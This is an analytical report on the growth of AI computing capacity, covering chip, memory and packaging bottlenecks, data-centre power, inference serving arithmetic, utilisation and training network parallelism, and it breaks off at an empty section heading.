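Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used more than 90% of the world's advanced packaging capacity and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in 2025, but only about 12% of the most advanced logic wafers. This suggests that packaging and HBM are the bottleneck. An AI chip designer that needs more wafers can outbid phone makers for them, but AI companies already buy almost all the packaging and HBM, so a designer that needs more of those has to wait for new capacity.

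Packaging limited chip supply more than any other step in late 2024 and early 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). Using the midpoints of industry analysts' ranges, TSMC's capacity rose from roughly 14,500 packaging wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 37,500 a year later and 70,000 at the end of 2025. The analysts expect about 100,000 at the end of 2026. If capacity rises evenly within each year, average output doubled in 2025 and will grow by about 60% in 2026. For the computing capacity added each year to keep growing at 2.5× a year, each packaging wafer would have to provide about 1.6 times as much computing speed in 2026 as in 2025.

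Memory became the main limit during 2025. Designers had moved to chips that need more of it. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes, about twice the 141 in the older H200. New US export controls closed off the large Chinese market, where Samsung alone had shipped about 7 million memory stacks in December 2024. The four American designers then bought nearly the whole supply. HBM sales rose from about $18 billion in 2024 to $35 billion in 2025. All three makers are effectively sold out, and Epoch AI expects the shortage to last through 2027. Customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines, including ASML's circuit-printing machines.

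Dollar sales will be a poor guide to memory output from now on because prices are rising so steeply. A memory shortage limits the number of chips more than it limits their combined peak speed. Nvidia's Rubin has the same 288 gigabytes of memory as the B300 but nearly four times its 8-bit speed, so a given supply of memory supports nearly four times as many H100-equivalents (H100e) when it goes into Rubins instead of B300s. Users whose chips spend most of their time waiting on memory will gain much less.

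Logic wafers could be the next problem. Most AI chips sold in 2025 used TSMC's 5-nanometre family of processes, but Rubin moves to 3 nanometres, where total output is smaller. The four designers' 12% came to about 400,000 wafers. That would have been more than a quarter of world output at 3 nanometres in 2025, which Epoch AI estimates at about 1.4 million wafers. If AI companies doubled their orders, they would need more than half of that output, and outbidding phone makers would become much more expensive.

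In May 2026, *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips*, a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, described chip production as a binding constraint on the whole build-out because demand had exceeded many manufacturers' forecasts. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reported that demand still exceeded supply in November.

### Growth in new additions

Epoch AI uses company accounts to estimate how fast quarterly additions grew, which was roughly 6× in 2023 and 2.5× a year since 2024. For Nvidia, it splits reported revenue from computing chips among the models, using analysts' estimates of the mix, and then divides by each model's price to get the number of chips. For Google's TPUs, it starts from the accounts of Broadcom, which supplies them. The estimates for Amazon are the weakest because the evidence is mostly indirect. Epoch AI notes that most of its estimates could be off by a factor of about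 1.5 in either direction. The growth rates are more reliable than the amounts themselves, because an error that stays the same from year to year cancels out.

According to Epoch AI's data for individual chips, Nvidia and Google together added about 91,000 H100e in the last quarter of 2022. In the last quarter of 2023 they added 534,000, or 5.9 times as many. Nearly 90% of the increase came from Nvidia's H100, whose quarterly shipments rose from about 32,000 to 422,000.

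The raw totals can overstate growth between 2023 and 2024 because figures for AMD, Amazon and Huawei begin only in 2024. Those three supplied a quarter of the capacity added in the first three months of that year. Compared with the same months of 2023, added capacity grew by 7.9× in the raw totals but by 5.9× for Nvidia and Google alone.

It is unclear whether growth has slowed further since 2024. Epoch AI finds some sign of a slowdown, but the change is not statistically significant and could be a lull between chip generations. Nvidia had not recorded any Rubin sales by the end of its July 2026 quarter.

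Two developments suggest that any slowdown in chip supply is temporary. First, shipments of Google's TPUs kept accelerating. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, equivalent to 2 million H100s and double the previous quarter's total. All chip designers together averaged about 3.3 million H100 equivalents a quarter in 2025. Second, Broadcom's revenue from AI chips was $16.7 billion in its third quarter, more than three times the figure a year earlier, and the company forecast $21.7 billion for the next quarter, according to Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027*.

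Each Rubin chip counts as almost 9 H100e, against a little over 2 for a B300. At the 72,000 chips a month given in a Korean news report on Rubin shipments, Rubin alone would add about 1.9 million H100e a quarter. The series will probably pick up again once it includes these sales. That rebound will somewhat overstate the improvement in the hardware, because much of Rubin's 8-bit speed came from giving more of the chip to short number formats.

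### Chips sold and chips running

Of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025, 12 to 16 million were probably running. Epoch AI more recently estimated that peak capacity grew 2.6× in the year to mid-2026, which implies a stock of about 31 million by then. Extending the 2.5× trend in additions gives a similar 33 million for mid-2026 and about 42 million for the end of September. If chips start running one or two quarters after they are sold, about 26 to 33 million H100e were running at the end of September. These figures are extrapolations, and they are a little high if the lull was real.

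Steady growth in additions is enough to explain why the stock's growth slowed from 3× during 2025 to 2.6×. After the surge of 2023, additions were large compared with the existing stock, so the stock at first grew faster than the additions did. When additions grow at a steady rate, growth in the stock gradually settles at the same rate, and on current trends it should approach 2.5×.

The lag between a chip's sale and its use matters more when the stock of chips grows quickly. At growth of 2.6× a year, chips sold in the latest quarter make up about a fifth of everything sold so far. CoreWeave's experience suggests that a well-prepared company needs much less than a quarter to install its chips. But Nvidia can record a sale before the final customer has the chip, for example when it sells to a server maker, so the lag is probably longer than the installation time. Nvidia also reportedly held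 about 700,000 unsold H200s at the end of 2025, mostly in the hope of selling them to China, and Epoch AI's sales figures exclude these. The stock also includes chips that owners have since retired, but this makes little difference because so many of the chips are recent.

### Capital expenditure

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta invested about $410 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. At the hyperscalers' growth rate of about 70% a year, that implies about $240 billion for 2024 and $140 billion for 2023. In April 2026, Axios' *AI's compute wars* put expected hyperscaler spending for the year at nearly $700 billion. By October, the same four companies planned to spend up to $740 billion, according to Fortune, or up to 80% more than in 2025.

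Much of this money doesn't buy chips. Buyers worldwide spent about $196 billion on AI chips in 2025, less than half of what those four companies alone invested. Axios notes that part of the 2026 total pays for future capacity, such as leases and power contracts.

Spending also buys less extra capacity when factories are full. Epoch AI reports that rental prices for AI chips rose about 30% in early 2026, although the chips themselves were still getting cheaper per operation. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimated that demand for tokens was growing much faster than supply. In such a market, part of each additional dollar goes into higher prices, so price-performance can fall as spending rises.

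### How one company can outgrow the world

A company that starts with a small share of the world's chips can increase that share, so its computing capacity can grow faster than the world's. OpenAI has published the power capacity of the data centres it uses, which was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. To estimate the number of chips from these figures, Epoch AI assumes that each year's new capacity had the same mix of chips as Nvidia's sales several months earlier. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* gives the example of OpenAI adding 100 megawatts in a year when Nvidia sells equal numbers of a 1,500-watt chip and a 1,000-watt chip. The 1,500-watt chips would take 60 megawatts and the 1,000-watt chips 40, which comes to 40,000 of each.

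By this method, OpenAI's computing capacity grew 17-fold in two years, from about 103,000 H100 equivalents to 1.74 million. Its share of world capacity depends on how many of the chips sold by then were running.

| Developer | H100e in use, end of 2025 | 90% interval | Share of 16 million | Share of 12 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 | 11% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 | 10% | 13% |
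| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 | 7% | 10% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 | 6% | 8% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 | 4% | 5% |
| **All five** | **6.13 million** | | **38%** | **51%** |

The other half or so runs smaller developers' models, open-weight models and older kinds of machine learning, such as the systems that choose what people see on Instagram. OpenAI's and Anthropic's shares are somewhat understated because they leave out the chips Microsoft and Amazon use to run these companies' models for their own cloud customers. Epoch AI thinks that counting those chips would add about 25% to each share.

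A developer can expand its capacity by renting existing chips. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, about 300,000 H100e, and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year. The deal added at least a quarter of the capacity Anthropic had at the end of 2025, without increasing the world's total. Anthropic's spending on computing has been growing about 4× a year and OpenAI's about 3×, while the hyperscalers' investment has been growing 1.7× a year.

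How long this can last follows from two growth rates. If a group's capacity grows by a factor *g* a year and the world's by *w*, its share grows by *g*/*w*, and

> years to reach share *S* from share *s* = ln(*S*/*s*) / ln(*g*/*w*)

In Epoch AI's illustration, two leading developers take about five years to reach an 80% share. The newer estimates put OpenAI and Anthropic together at 18% of running capacity at the start of 2026, or 24% under the longer lag. Growth in world capacity has also slowed from 3× to 2.6×, so the two companies would run out of room to increase their share sooner.

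| Group growing 4× a year | Starting share | Years to 80% if the world grows 3× | Years to 80% if the world grows 2.6× |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic | 18–24% | 4.1–5.1 | 2.8–3.4 |
| All five developers | 38–51% | 1.6–2.6 | 1.0–1.7 |

The bottom row is an extreme case, since nobody has shown that Google's and Meta's AI divisions are quadrupling their capacity every year. For OpenAI and Anthropic, the range is late 2028 to early 2031. The earlier end seems more likely, because 80% is a generous ceiling. Google says about half of its machine-learning capacity goes to its cloud business. It needs a good deal of the rest for advertising and recommendations, and Meta also needs much of its own capacity for these uses. Rising rents would push out some smaller users, but not advertising and recommendations.

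Once a developer can no longer increase its share of the world's computing capacity, it can keep quadrupling its own capacity each year only if the world total also quadruples. With price-performance improving 1.49× a year, spending would have to grow about 2.7× a year. AI capital expenditure is approaching $1 trillion a year, or almost 1% of gross world product. Two years of 2.7× growth would bring it to about 7%, and a third year to nearly 20%. Epoch AI concludes that such growth would be possible only if AI were already speeding up the whole economy.

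### Buildings and electricity

The largest AI data centre by power is the one Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana. In November 2026 it could draw about 1,037 megawatts for its computing equipment, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*. Colossus 2 in Tennessee followed with 946 megawatts and OpenAI's site at Abilene, Texas, with 824. For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. Colossus 2 has the most computing capacity, because its chips do more arithmetic per watt than those at New Carlisle.

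Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, or grown 2.3× a year. Over the same period, Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven months, or grown 3.3× a year. The ratio of the two growth rates is 1.43×, almost exactly the long-run annual improvement in chips' performance per watt, so larger sites and more efficient chips together explain the whole trend in computing capacity.

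The largest sites usually go from empty land to first operation in under two years. Reaching a gigawatt has taken, or is due to take, between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. The hub also listed five sites that would probably pass a gigawatt of total power, including cooling, between January and July 2026. New Carlisle and Colossus 2 appear to have done so. The other three each had at most 824 megawatts of computing equipment in November, so if cooling and losses add 20%, none had reached a gigawatt. They were several months late, a modest delay for projects of this size.

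A lack of electricity may hold back growth for longer. If the stock of chips grows 2.6× a year and efficiency improves by 40%, power demand grows almost 1.9× a year, from a base that Epoch AI already puts in the tens of gigawatts. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, reports that grid capacity, permitting rules and political opposition are all tightening in the United States. The country had almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters in May 2025, and its large power plants have historically taken two to six years to build. So far, though, the shortage of memory and chips seems to have held back the build-out more than the supply of power has.

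### Does each tenfold increase add a year?

Epoch AI has argued that growth will slow because bigger projects take longer, with lead time rising by roughly a year for every tenfold increase in scale. A developer that needs $30 million of computing can rent it almost at once. Buying tens of thousands of chips takes about half a year, building a data centre that costs a few billion dollars takes one to two years, and building one that costs tens of billions takes two to three. A $300 billion project may need more chips than existing factories can make, and a new factory takes four to five years to build.

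Longer lead times delay growth, but they don't necessarily slow it. If every project took two years and companies ordered two years ahead, capacity would grow as fast as if projects took no time. The argument that lead times slow growth also assumes that investors put in money in steps and wait to see what each step earns before paying for the next, so the waiting times add up. OpenAI's computing stock was worth about $15 billion in 2025 and was growing 2.2× a year. At that rate it would reach a trillion dollars around 2030, or around 2035 with Epoch AI's adjustment for lead times.

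Lead times can be shorter. xAI had Colossus 1 running in 122 days after hearing that it would take 24 months, and doubled it to 200,000 chips in another 92, according to xAI's *Our gigafactory of compute*. Epoch AI also acknowledges that a tenfold increase might add only four months.

The premise about investors has held up worse. OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025, so its spending growth rose instead of slowing as predicted. Companies are also committing money well in advance. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that Broadcom and the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone plan to enable more than 20 gigawatts of capacity for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2028. The first $35 billion pays for one gigawatt. At that price, 20 gigawatts would cost $700 billion, about as much as the hyperscalers invest in a year. Most of the buildings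 would be started before anyone knew what the early ones had earned.

The argument is stronger for chip factories. A data centre owner can open one building at a time and start on several sites at once, but a memory maker has to commit to a production line years before it knows what the chips will sell for. Memory makers that guess too high are left with expensive idle factories, so they have good reason to expand more slowly than their customers would like. SK Hynix's customers have offered to pay for its production lines in an attempt to take over that risk.

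## Memory, utilisation and serving software

An installed, powered chip still delivers much less than its advertised speed. The gap depends on the task, the number of users who share the chip and the software that schedules the work.

### Arithmetic and data movement

To run one step of a model, a chip has to fetch numbers from memory and do arithmetic on them. It can fetch the numbers for the next layer of the model while it works on the current one, so the step takes about as long as the slower of the two activities:

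> time per step = max(compute time, bandwidth time)

Compute time is the number of operations divided by the chip's speed, and bandwidth time is the number of bytes divided by its memory bandwidth. *Transformer Inference Arithmetic* (kipply, 2022) found that a similarly simple model fits measured speeds well.

Whether arithmetic or memory access is slower depends on how many operations the chip performs on each number it fetches. In 2016, Nvidia's P100 could perform about 50 operations in the time it took to fetch one 16-bit number. The H100 can perform about 590 in the time it takes to fetch an 8-bit number. If a task needs fewer operations per number than the chip can perform in that time, arithmetic units sit idle.

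Arithmetic speed has grown faster than memory bandwidth, and engineers call the widening gap the memory wall. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* put the doubling time at 2.3 years for arithmetic speed and 4.1 years for memory bandwidth. Over ten years, those rates multiply arithmetic speed by about 20 and bandwidth by about 5. Part of the cause is that smaller transistors let designers fit more arithmetic units into the same area, but data enters a die mostly through connections along its edges, which don't get longer. High-bandwidth memory eases the problem by placing stacks of memory beside the die and connecting them to it with thousands of short wires.

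The gap between arithmetic speed and memory speed has widened very little recently. A GB200, from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, performs about 625 operations in the time it takes to fetch a 4-bit number from memory, hardly more than the H100's 590. Most of the widening happened earlier, when tensor cores multiplied arithmetic speed and memory couldn't keep up.

### Reading a prompt and writing an answer

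A language model handles a request in two stages. In prefill, it processes all the prompt's tokens in parallel and stores intermediate results for each one in the KV cache. In decoding, it generates the answer one token at a time, reading the whole cache for each new token.

Prefill uses each weight (one of the model's learned numbers) for many tokens at once. If every token uses every weight, a prompt of 8,000 tokens requires 16,000 operations per weight fetched, one multiplication and one addition for each token. That is far more than 625, so arithmetic limits the speed. Arithmetic also limits most of training, which processes many tokens in parallel too.

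In decoding, the model can't start on a token until it has finished the previous one. With a single user, the chip performs only two operations with each weight it fetches, so a GB200 would use about 0.3% of its arithmetic capacity.

Serving many users together in a batch solves much of this problem. The chip fetches each weight once and applies it to one token from every user in the batch. But each user has a separate KV cache, so the memory traffic for these caches grows with the batch.

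### One rack and one model

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) applies this to a GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 Blackwell chips, serving Kimi K2.6. This open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI has 1 trillion weights and uses about 32 billion of them for each token. At 4 bits each, the weights take up 500 gigabytes. The rack can perform 720×10^15 4-bit operations per second and move 576 terabytes per second to and from memory. Its standard request has a prompt of 8,000 tokens and an answer of 1,000.

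The weights require 2 × 32 billion operations per token, or about 5×10^14 for the prompt, which takes the rack 0.7 milliseconds. Attention, the step in which the model relates each token to earlier ones, raises the prefill time to about 1 millisecond per user. Moving the data takes 0.9 milliseconds for the whole batch and almost nothing extra per user.

In decoding, the rack reads all 500 gigabytes for every step, which takes 0.87 milliseconds. Over 1,000 tokens this comes to 868 milliseconds, however many users there are. Reading the KV caches adds about 0.5 milliseconds per user, and arithmetic takes about the same again. For a batch of *B* users, in milliseconds, the totals are

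> compute time ≈ 1.5 × *B*
>
> bandwidth time ≈ 869 + 0.5 × *B*

Chunked prefill lets a rack use its arithmetic units and memory bandwidth at the same time. The serving software cuts new prompts into pieces and processes them alongside the decoding steps of earlier users, so the cycle takes only as long as the longer of the two stages. If the rack finished prefill before it began decoding, bandwidth would sit idle during prefill and arithmetic units during decoding. At 870 users, separate stages would take 870 + 1,304 = 2,174 milliseconds, while overlapping stages take about 1,305, which raises output by two-thirds on the same hardware.

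The table applies the two formulas with chunked prefill, before any allowance for real-world losses.

| Users in the batch | Compute time (ms) | Bandwidth time (ms) | Rack output (tokens per second) | Speed per user (tokens per second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 150 | 919 | 109,000 | 1,090 |
| 400 | 600 | 1,069 | 374,000 | 940 |
| 870 | 1,305 | 1,304 | 667,000 | 770 |
| 2,000 | 3,000 | 1,869 | 667,000 | 330 |

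Up to about 870 users, a bigger batch spreads the cost of reading the weights over more people. Beyond that point, arithmetic is the limit, and extra users only slow everyone else down. (Epoch AI also gives a lower figure of 0.3 milliseconds for the arithmetic in decoding, which would move the crossover to about 1,090.)

On real systems, responses to each user slow down much sooner. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) describes tests that the industry body MLCommons ran on Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin rack. Going from 5 simultaneous requests to 1,536 multiplied total output by 61 but cut each user's speed from 161 tokens per second to 32. The slowest tenth of requests waited at least 9 seconds for their first token, up from at least 0.2.

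Longer prompts lower the crossover, because the arithmetic for attention grows with the square of prompt length. At 25,000 tokens, Epoch AI finds that 130 users are enough to make arithmetic the limit. This calculation treats every prompt as new, but an AI agent resends its whole history at every turn, and the system can reuse most of the KV cache from the turn before. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) presents a benchmark built from recorded coding sessions in which the system can reuse more than 95% of the cache. With 95% reuse, only 1,250 tokens of a 25,000-token prompt need processing, but decoding still has to read the cache for all 25,000. Memory therefore limits agents much more than Epoch AI's crossover suggests.

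Speculative decoding gets more output from each reading of the weights. A small draft model predicts several tokens ahead, and the large model checks all the predictions in one step, keeping those that match its own output. Epoch AI estimates that this triples decoding output at a fixed batch size but raises total output by a factor of only 1.6 to 2, because prefill gets no faster. The method uses spare arithmetic capacity to save memory bandwidth, so it stops raising total output once arithmetic capacity is the limit.

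### From theory to measured speed

Real racks also lose time to communication between chips, uneven workloads and imperfect software. To measure these losses, Epoch AI compared its formulas with 111 runs of Kimi K2.5 from SemiAnalysis's public benchmark, InferenceX. K2.5 appears to have the same design as K2.6. In the best fit, chips reached 65% of their peak arithmetic speed and 30% of their peak bandwidth, with a fixed delay of 5 milliseconds per token.

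The 30% is surprisingly low, partly because it also accounts for the time chips spend sending data to one another. With all losses included, Epoch AI's estimate for the rack falls from about 640,000 tokens per second to 400,000, a loss of 37%, which is close to the 35% lost in arithmetic alone. At the large batch sizes that maximise output, arithmetic is the main limit, so poor use of bandwidth has little effect on output. A service that promised each user a fast response would have to use smaller batches and lose much more.

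The 400,000 figure is also an extrapolation, because the largest test runs used far fewer than 72 chips. Before fitting, the formulas overestimated the test results about fivefold on average, though the error was smaller for runs with high output.

### World supply and demand for tokens

By the end of 2025, Nvidia had sold 1.9 million GB200 and 1.5 million GB300 chips, about 40% of the world's AI computing capacity. Epoch AI calculates what they could produce if all of them were installed in 72-chip racks and served Kimi K2.6.

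| Prompt length (tokens) | World output (tokens per second) |
|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion |
| 25,000 | 6 billion |
| 128,000 | 500 million |

The fortyfold range comes entirely from prompt length, so the world's capacity to serve AI has no single value. The figures overstate the capacity available for serving because they assume that nobody uses these chips for training or experiments, which take about half of OpenAI's capacity. Epoch AI also leaves out the other 60% of the world's AI computing capacity, which lowers the figures.

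Google reported processing 1.2 billion tokens per second, a figure that probably includes prompts as well as answers. The research group Exponential View estimates the world total at about 5 billion. Both measures of demand have been growing about 10× a year, while Epoch AI expects supply to grow 3.4× a year.

Epoch AI also estimates how many tokens software engineers could demand. Meta's employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month, or about 1 million output tokens per person per day. Some Apple engineers may reportedly spend up to $300 a day, enough for about 25 million output tokens from Kimi K2.6. If every engineer who uses AI daily used tokens at those rates, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens per second in total. With the longest prompts, the upper figure is eight times what the Blackwell chips could supply.

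Worldwide, the supply of output tokens appears to be well above demand. With eight prompt tokens for every output token, demand of 5 billion tokens per second includes about 560 million output tokens, a thirty-sixth of the supply when prompts are short. If demand grew 10× a year and supply 3.4×, demand would catch up in a little over three years, or in almost two and a half if every prompt had 128,000 tokens. Yet rents for AI chips were already rising in early 2026, and Anthropic was cutting its customers' quotas at peak hours.

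Model size probably explains part of this conflict. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 cost 7.5 times as much per output token as Kimi K2.6. Epoch AI guesses that half of that price was profit margin, which would still make GPT-5.5 almost four times as expensive to serve. Capacity for the largest models can therefore be scarce while capacity for smaller ones is plentiful. The tenfold growth in demand is also hard to interpret, because it mixes large and small models and covers a period when many prices fell. Epoch AI's conclusion that demand is growing faster than supply seems sound, but these figures can't date the shortage to within a year or two.

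### The Inference Performance Index

H100-equivalents ignore memory, so they are a poor measure of inference capacity. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index as a replacement. The index estimates how much of a fixed workload each chip can serve, accounting for memory and communication between chips, and uses the GB300 as its unit.

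Nexithon Technologies reports that the index rates a GB300 at about 25 times an H100 on agentic work, although the GB300's peak 8-bit speed is only 2.5 times as high. Connecting the chips in groups of 72 instead of 8 accounts for a factor of about 1.9.

Memory size probably explains much of the rest, because a model's weights take up a fixed amount of space and only the remainder can hold users' caches. For example, eight H100s have 640 gigabytes of memory. Kimi K2.6's weights leave 140 gigabytes free, enough for about 31 users with 128,000 tokens each. Eight B300s have 2,304 gigabytes, which leaves about 1,800 after the weights, enough for 400 such users. The B300s therefore have 3.6 times as much memory but room for 13 times as many users. This example only illustrates the mechanism, and Epoch AI's own calculation covers much more. Quilici and colleagues measured a milder effect in the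 B300, which has 50% more memory than the B200 and had room for about twice as many tokens of cache.

Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* combines the index with chip sales to get the 4.6× annual growth in agentic capacity, against 2.6× for 8-bit computing capacity. Most of the gap plausibly comes from the changing mix of chips. Suppose the world had only H100s and GB300s. Per unit of 8-bit speed, a GB300 does ten times as much agentic work as an H100. If GB300s rose from 25% to 53% of the stock's 8-bit speed, average agentic work per unit of speed would rise from 3.25 to 5.77 times that of an H100. That is an increase of nearly 1.8×, about the ratio of 4.6 to 2.6.

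That kind of growth has a limit. If GB300s replaced every H100, the average would stop at 10, after one more gain of about 1.7. The gap will last only if each new generation improves much more on agentic work than in peak speed.

Koparkar (2026), in *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt*, reports Nvidia's own measurements, in which Rubin racks produced up to 30 times as much agentic output per megawatt as GB300 racks, although peak 8-bit speed per watt rose only about twofold. The 30-fold figure is for the most favourable operating point. The ratio can become very large at a speed per user that the older rack can barely reach, so the average gain across a real fleet should be much smaller.

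Memory supply is a stronger reason to expect the gap to narrow. Epoch AI finds that the total memory bandwidth of AI chips has grown 4.1× a year, faster than their arithmetic speed. AI companies achieved this partly by taking over almost all the supply of high-bandwidth memory, which they can't repeat. In the long run, the slower-growing resource limits overall growth.

The index also holds the workload fixed, while real workloads are becoming more demanding. Kimi K3, the successor to K2.6, has 2.8 trillion weights and doesn't fit on a server with eight B200s. Larger models and longer sessions use up part of the gain, so the number of agents the world can run may grow more slowly than 4.6× a year. The gap will probably last while Rubin replaces older chips and then shrink, perhaps to nothing.

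### Software gains on unchanged chips

Rerunning the same benchmark on the same chip can isolate the effect of software changes. Tom's Hardware's *InferenceMax AI benchmark tests software stacks, efficiency, and TCO* describes the first version of InferenceX, which ran every night to track this effect. Quilici and colleagues report several individual improvements on agentic workloads in vLLM and SGLang, two widely used open-source serving programs.

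| Software change | Program | Gain in output |
|---|---|---|
| Keep old cache in the server's ordinary memory instead of recomputing it | vLLM | 82% |
| Reuse one compiled program for prompts of every length | SGLang | 27% |
| Stop new prompts from crowding out decoding | SGLang | 141% |
| Skip an unnecessary copy of the prompt | SGLang | 13% |

Multiplying these gains together would be misleading, because they come from different models, chips and starting points. The largest gain also came with a longer typical wait for the first token, which rose from 36.5 to 59 seconds. A test of speed alone would have missed a fault in one SGLang setup that put cached data in the wrong place. With the fault, the model found only 2 of 128 facts hidden in a long text. After the repair, it found all 128.

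Whole systems show larger differences. doubleAI's *GB300 speed on B200 hardware* (2026) reports that the company's AI-written optimisations tripled vLLM's peak output on the same B200 chips. Nexithon Technologies describes a test by the storage company WEKA and the cloud company Nebius, in which a shared store for old cache raised output per chip 3.7-fold, though this required extra flash storage as well as software. Both results come from companies with a commercial interest in them, and each covers a single model, but they suggest that ordinary serving systems still waste a good deal of capacity.

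Much of the gain comes soon after a chip or model is released, when the software is still poor. *Nvidia Blackwell Cuts AI Inference Costs 35x Per Token* (Hart, 2026), a second-hand account, reports that the cost of a million tokens from one open model on Blackwell fell from $0.11 to $0.02 within two months. In the first week after Kimi K3's release, vLLM was unusable for long sessions on AMD's MI355X chip. If every new chip starts at a third of its potential and engineers bring it up to two-thirds, output doubles within each generation, but the next generation starts again at a third, so this tuning adds nothing to growth from one generation to the next. A forecaster who annualised two months of early tuning would greatly overstate growth.

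Other improvements, such as speculative decoding and cache reuse, carry over to new hardware because they reduce the work that an answer requires. They also have diminishing returns. Once a system reuses 95% of a prompt's cache, perfect reuse could save only the last 5% of the original prefill work. Further growth in serving efficiency depends on new ideas, including model designs that need less memory per token. No source here gives a reliable yearly rate for software alone, and the 4.6× figure for agentic capacity cannot be used instead because much of it comes from new hardware.

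### The ceiling on utilisation

Utilisation can't exceed 100%, so its total contribution to growth is limited. A training run that starts at 40% could gain at most a factor of 2.5, which equals one year's growth in new computing hardware. A more realistic rise to 60% would give a factor of 1.5, or about five months of that growth. In Epoch AI's rack, perfect software could raise arithmetic speed by at most a factor of 1.54 and memory speed by at most 3.3.

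Utilisation in training shows little sign of steady improvement. Google reported 46% for its PaLM model in 2022, and Meta reported 38% to 43% for Llama 3 in 2024. Epoch AI's estimated trend of about 1.1× a year is uncertain. Growth at that rate would take utilisation from 40% to 100% in under ten years, but practical limits would stop it well before then. Larger runs spend more time passing data between chips, so engineers have to keep improving their software just to hold utilisation steady.

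## Networks inside the data centre

In each step of a training run, the chips process a batch of text, calculate how every weight should change, and update the model. The next step starts from the updated weights, so no chip can begin it until the others have finished and shared their results. A hundred thousand chips therefore work as one large computer only if the interconnect moves data fast enough to keep them busy and nearly all of them are working at the same time.

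### Ways of splitting a training run

Engineers can divide the work in four main ways, and large runs combine several of them. In *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024) calculate how much data each method moves.

Data parallelism splits each batch of text among several groups of chips, each of which holds a full copy of the model. Each group ends the step with its own gradients, which are the calculated changes to the weights. The groups have to add up their gradients before they update the model, or the copies would no longer match. The traffic from this exchange depends on the number of weights, not on how much text each group processes.

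Pipeline parallelism splits the model by layer. One group of chips handles the first few layers and passes its results to the group with the next few, as on an assembly line. It sends little data, just one list of numbers per token at each handover. The drawback is idle time, because the last group has nothing to do until the first results reach it. If the pipeline has *P* groups and engineers cut the batch into *m* pieces,

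> idle share = (*P* − 1) / (*P* − 1 + *m*)

With 16 groups, the chips are idle 48% of the time when there are 16 pieces and 19% of the time when there are 64. A newer schedule fills the gaps with calculations that no other group is waiting for. In theory it removes the idle time completely, but it needs about twice as much memory.

Tensor parallelism splits individual layers across chips. Each chip multiplies part of a matrix, and the chips often have to add up their partial results before continuing. This happens in every layer, in both the forward and backward passes, so tensor parallelism needs very fast links.

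Expert parallelism suits mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks, called experts. Different chips hold different experts, so each token's data has to travel to the chips that hold its experts. Any chip may have to send data to any other, and the pattern of traffic changes with the text.

Meta combined three of these methods in 2024, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). In one stage of training its largest model, it split each layer across 8 chips, divided the layers among 16 groups of chips, and ran 128 copies of the model side by side, for a total of 8 × 16 × 128 = 16,384 H100s.

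### The gradient exchange

If a model has 10 billion weights and each gradient takes 2 bytes, every copy of the model produces 20 GB of gradients per step. The copies combine these gradients in an exchange called an all-reduce, which must give every chip the total over all copies.

One common method arranges the chips in a ring. With four chips, each cuts its gradients into four parts. The chips pass parts to their neighbours, adding their own numbers as they go, and after three rounds each chip holds the finished total for one part. Three more rounds give every chip all the totals. Each chip has then sent six parts, or 1.5 times the volume of its gradients. With *N* chips the multiple is 2(*N* − 1)/*N*, which is close to 2 for any large group. The exchange therefore moves about 40 GB per chip. A link of 400 gigabits per second carries 50 GB per second, so the exchange takes about 0.8 seconds.

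If the calculations in a step take one second and the exchange has to wait for them, the chips spend 44% of their time waiting. Running the exchange during the calculations removes most of this loss. A chip calculates gradients layer by layer, starting from the last layer, and can send the finished ones while it works on the rest. As long as the calculations take longer than the exchange, only the last few transfers cause a delay.

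Sharding, or dividing one copy of the model among several chips, shortens the exchange between copies. If eight chips share a copy, each holds 1.25 billion weights and exchanges 5 GB with its counterparts in the other copies. The eight links work at once, so the exchange takes 0.1 seconds. However, the eight chips must also exchange data with one another during the calculations.

Doubling the speed of a link halves the transfer time. At 1.6 terabits per second, the original 40 GB takes 0.2 seconds. Switches that sum the gradients themselves can halve the traffic again, because each chip then sends its gradients once and receives the total once.

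Llama 3 shows how well these methods work together. Its largest version has 405 billion weights, and each chip handled about 3.2 billion of them. Meta sent gradients at 4 bytes each for accuracy. If the updated weights took 2 bytes each, every chip moved about 19 GB per step, which takes 0.4 seconds at 400 gigabits per second. The batch size of 16 million tokens and the chips' measured speed imply that a step took about 6 seconds. The exchange would have taken around 6% of that time even if none of it had overlapped with computation, and Meta overlapped much of it.

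### Fast groups of chips

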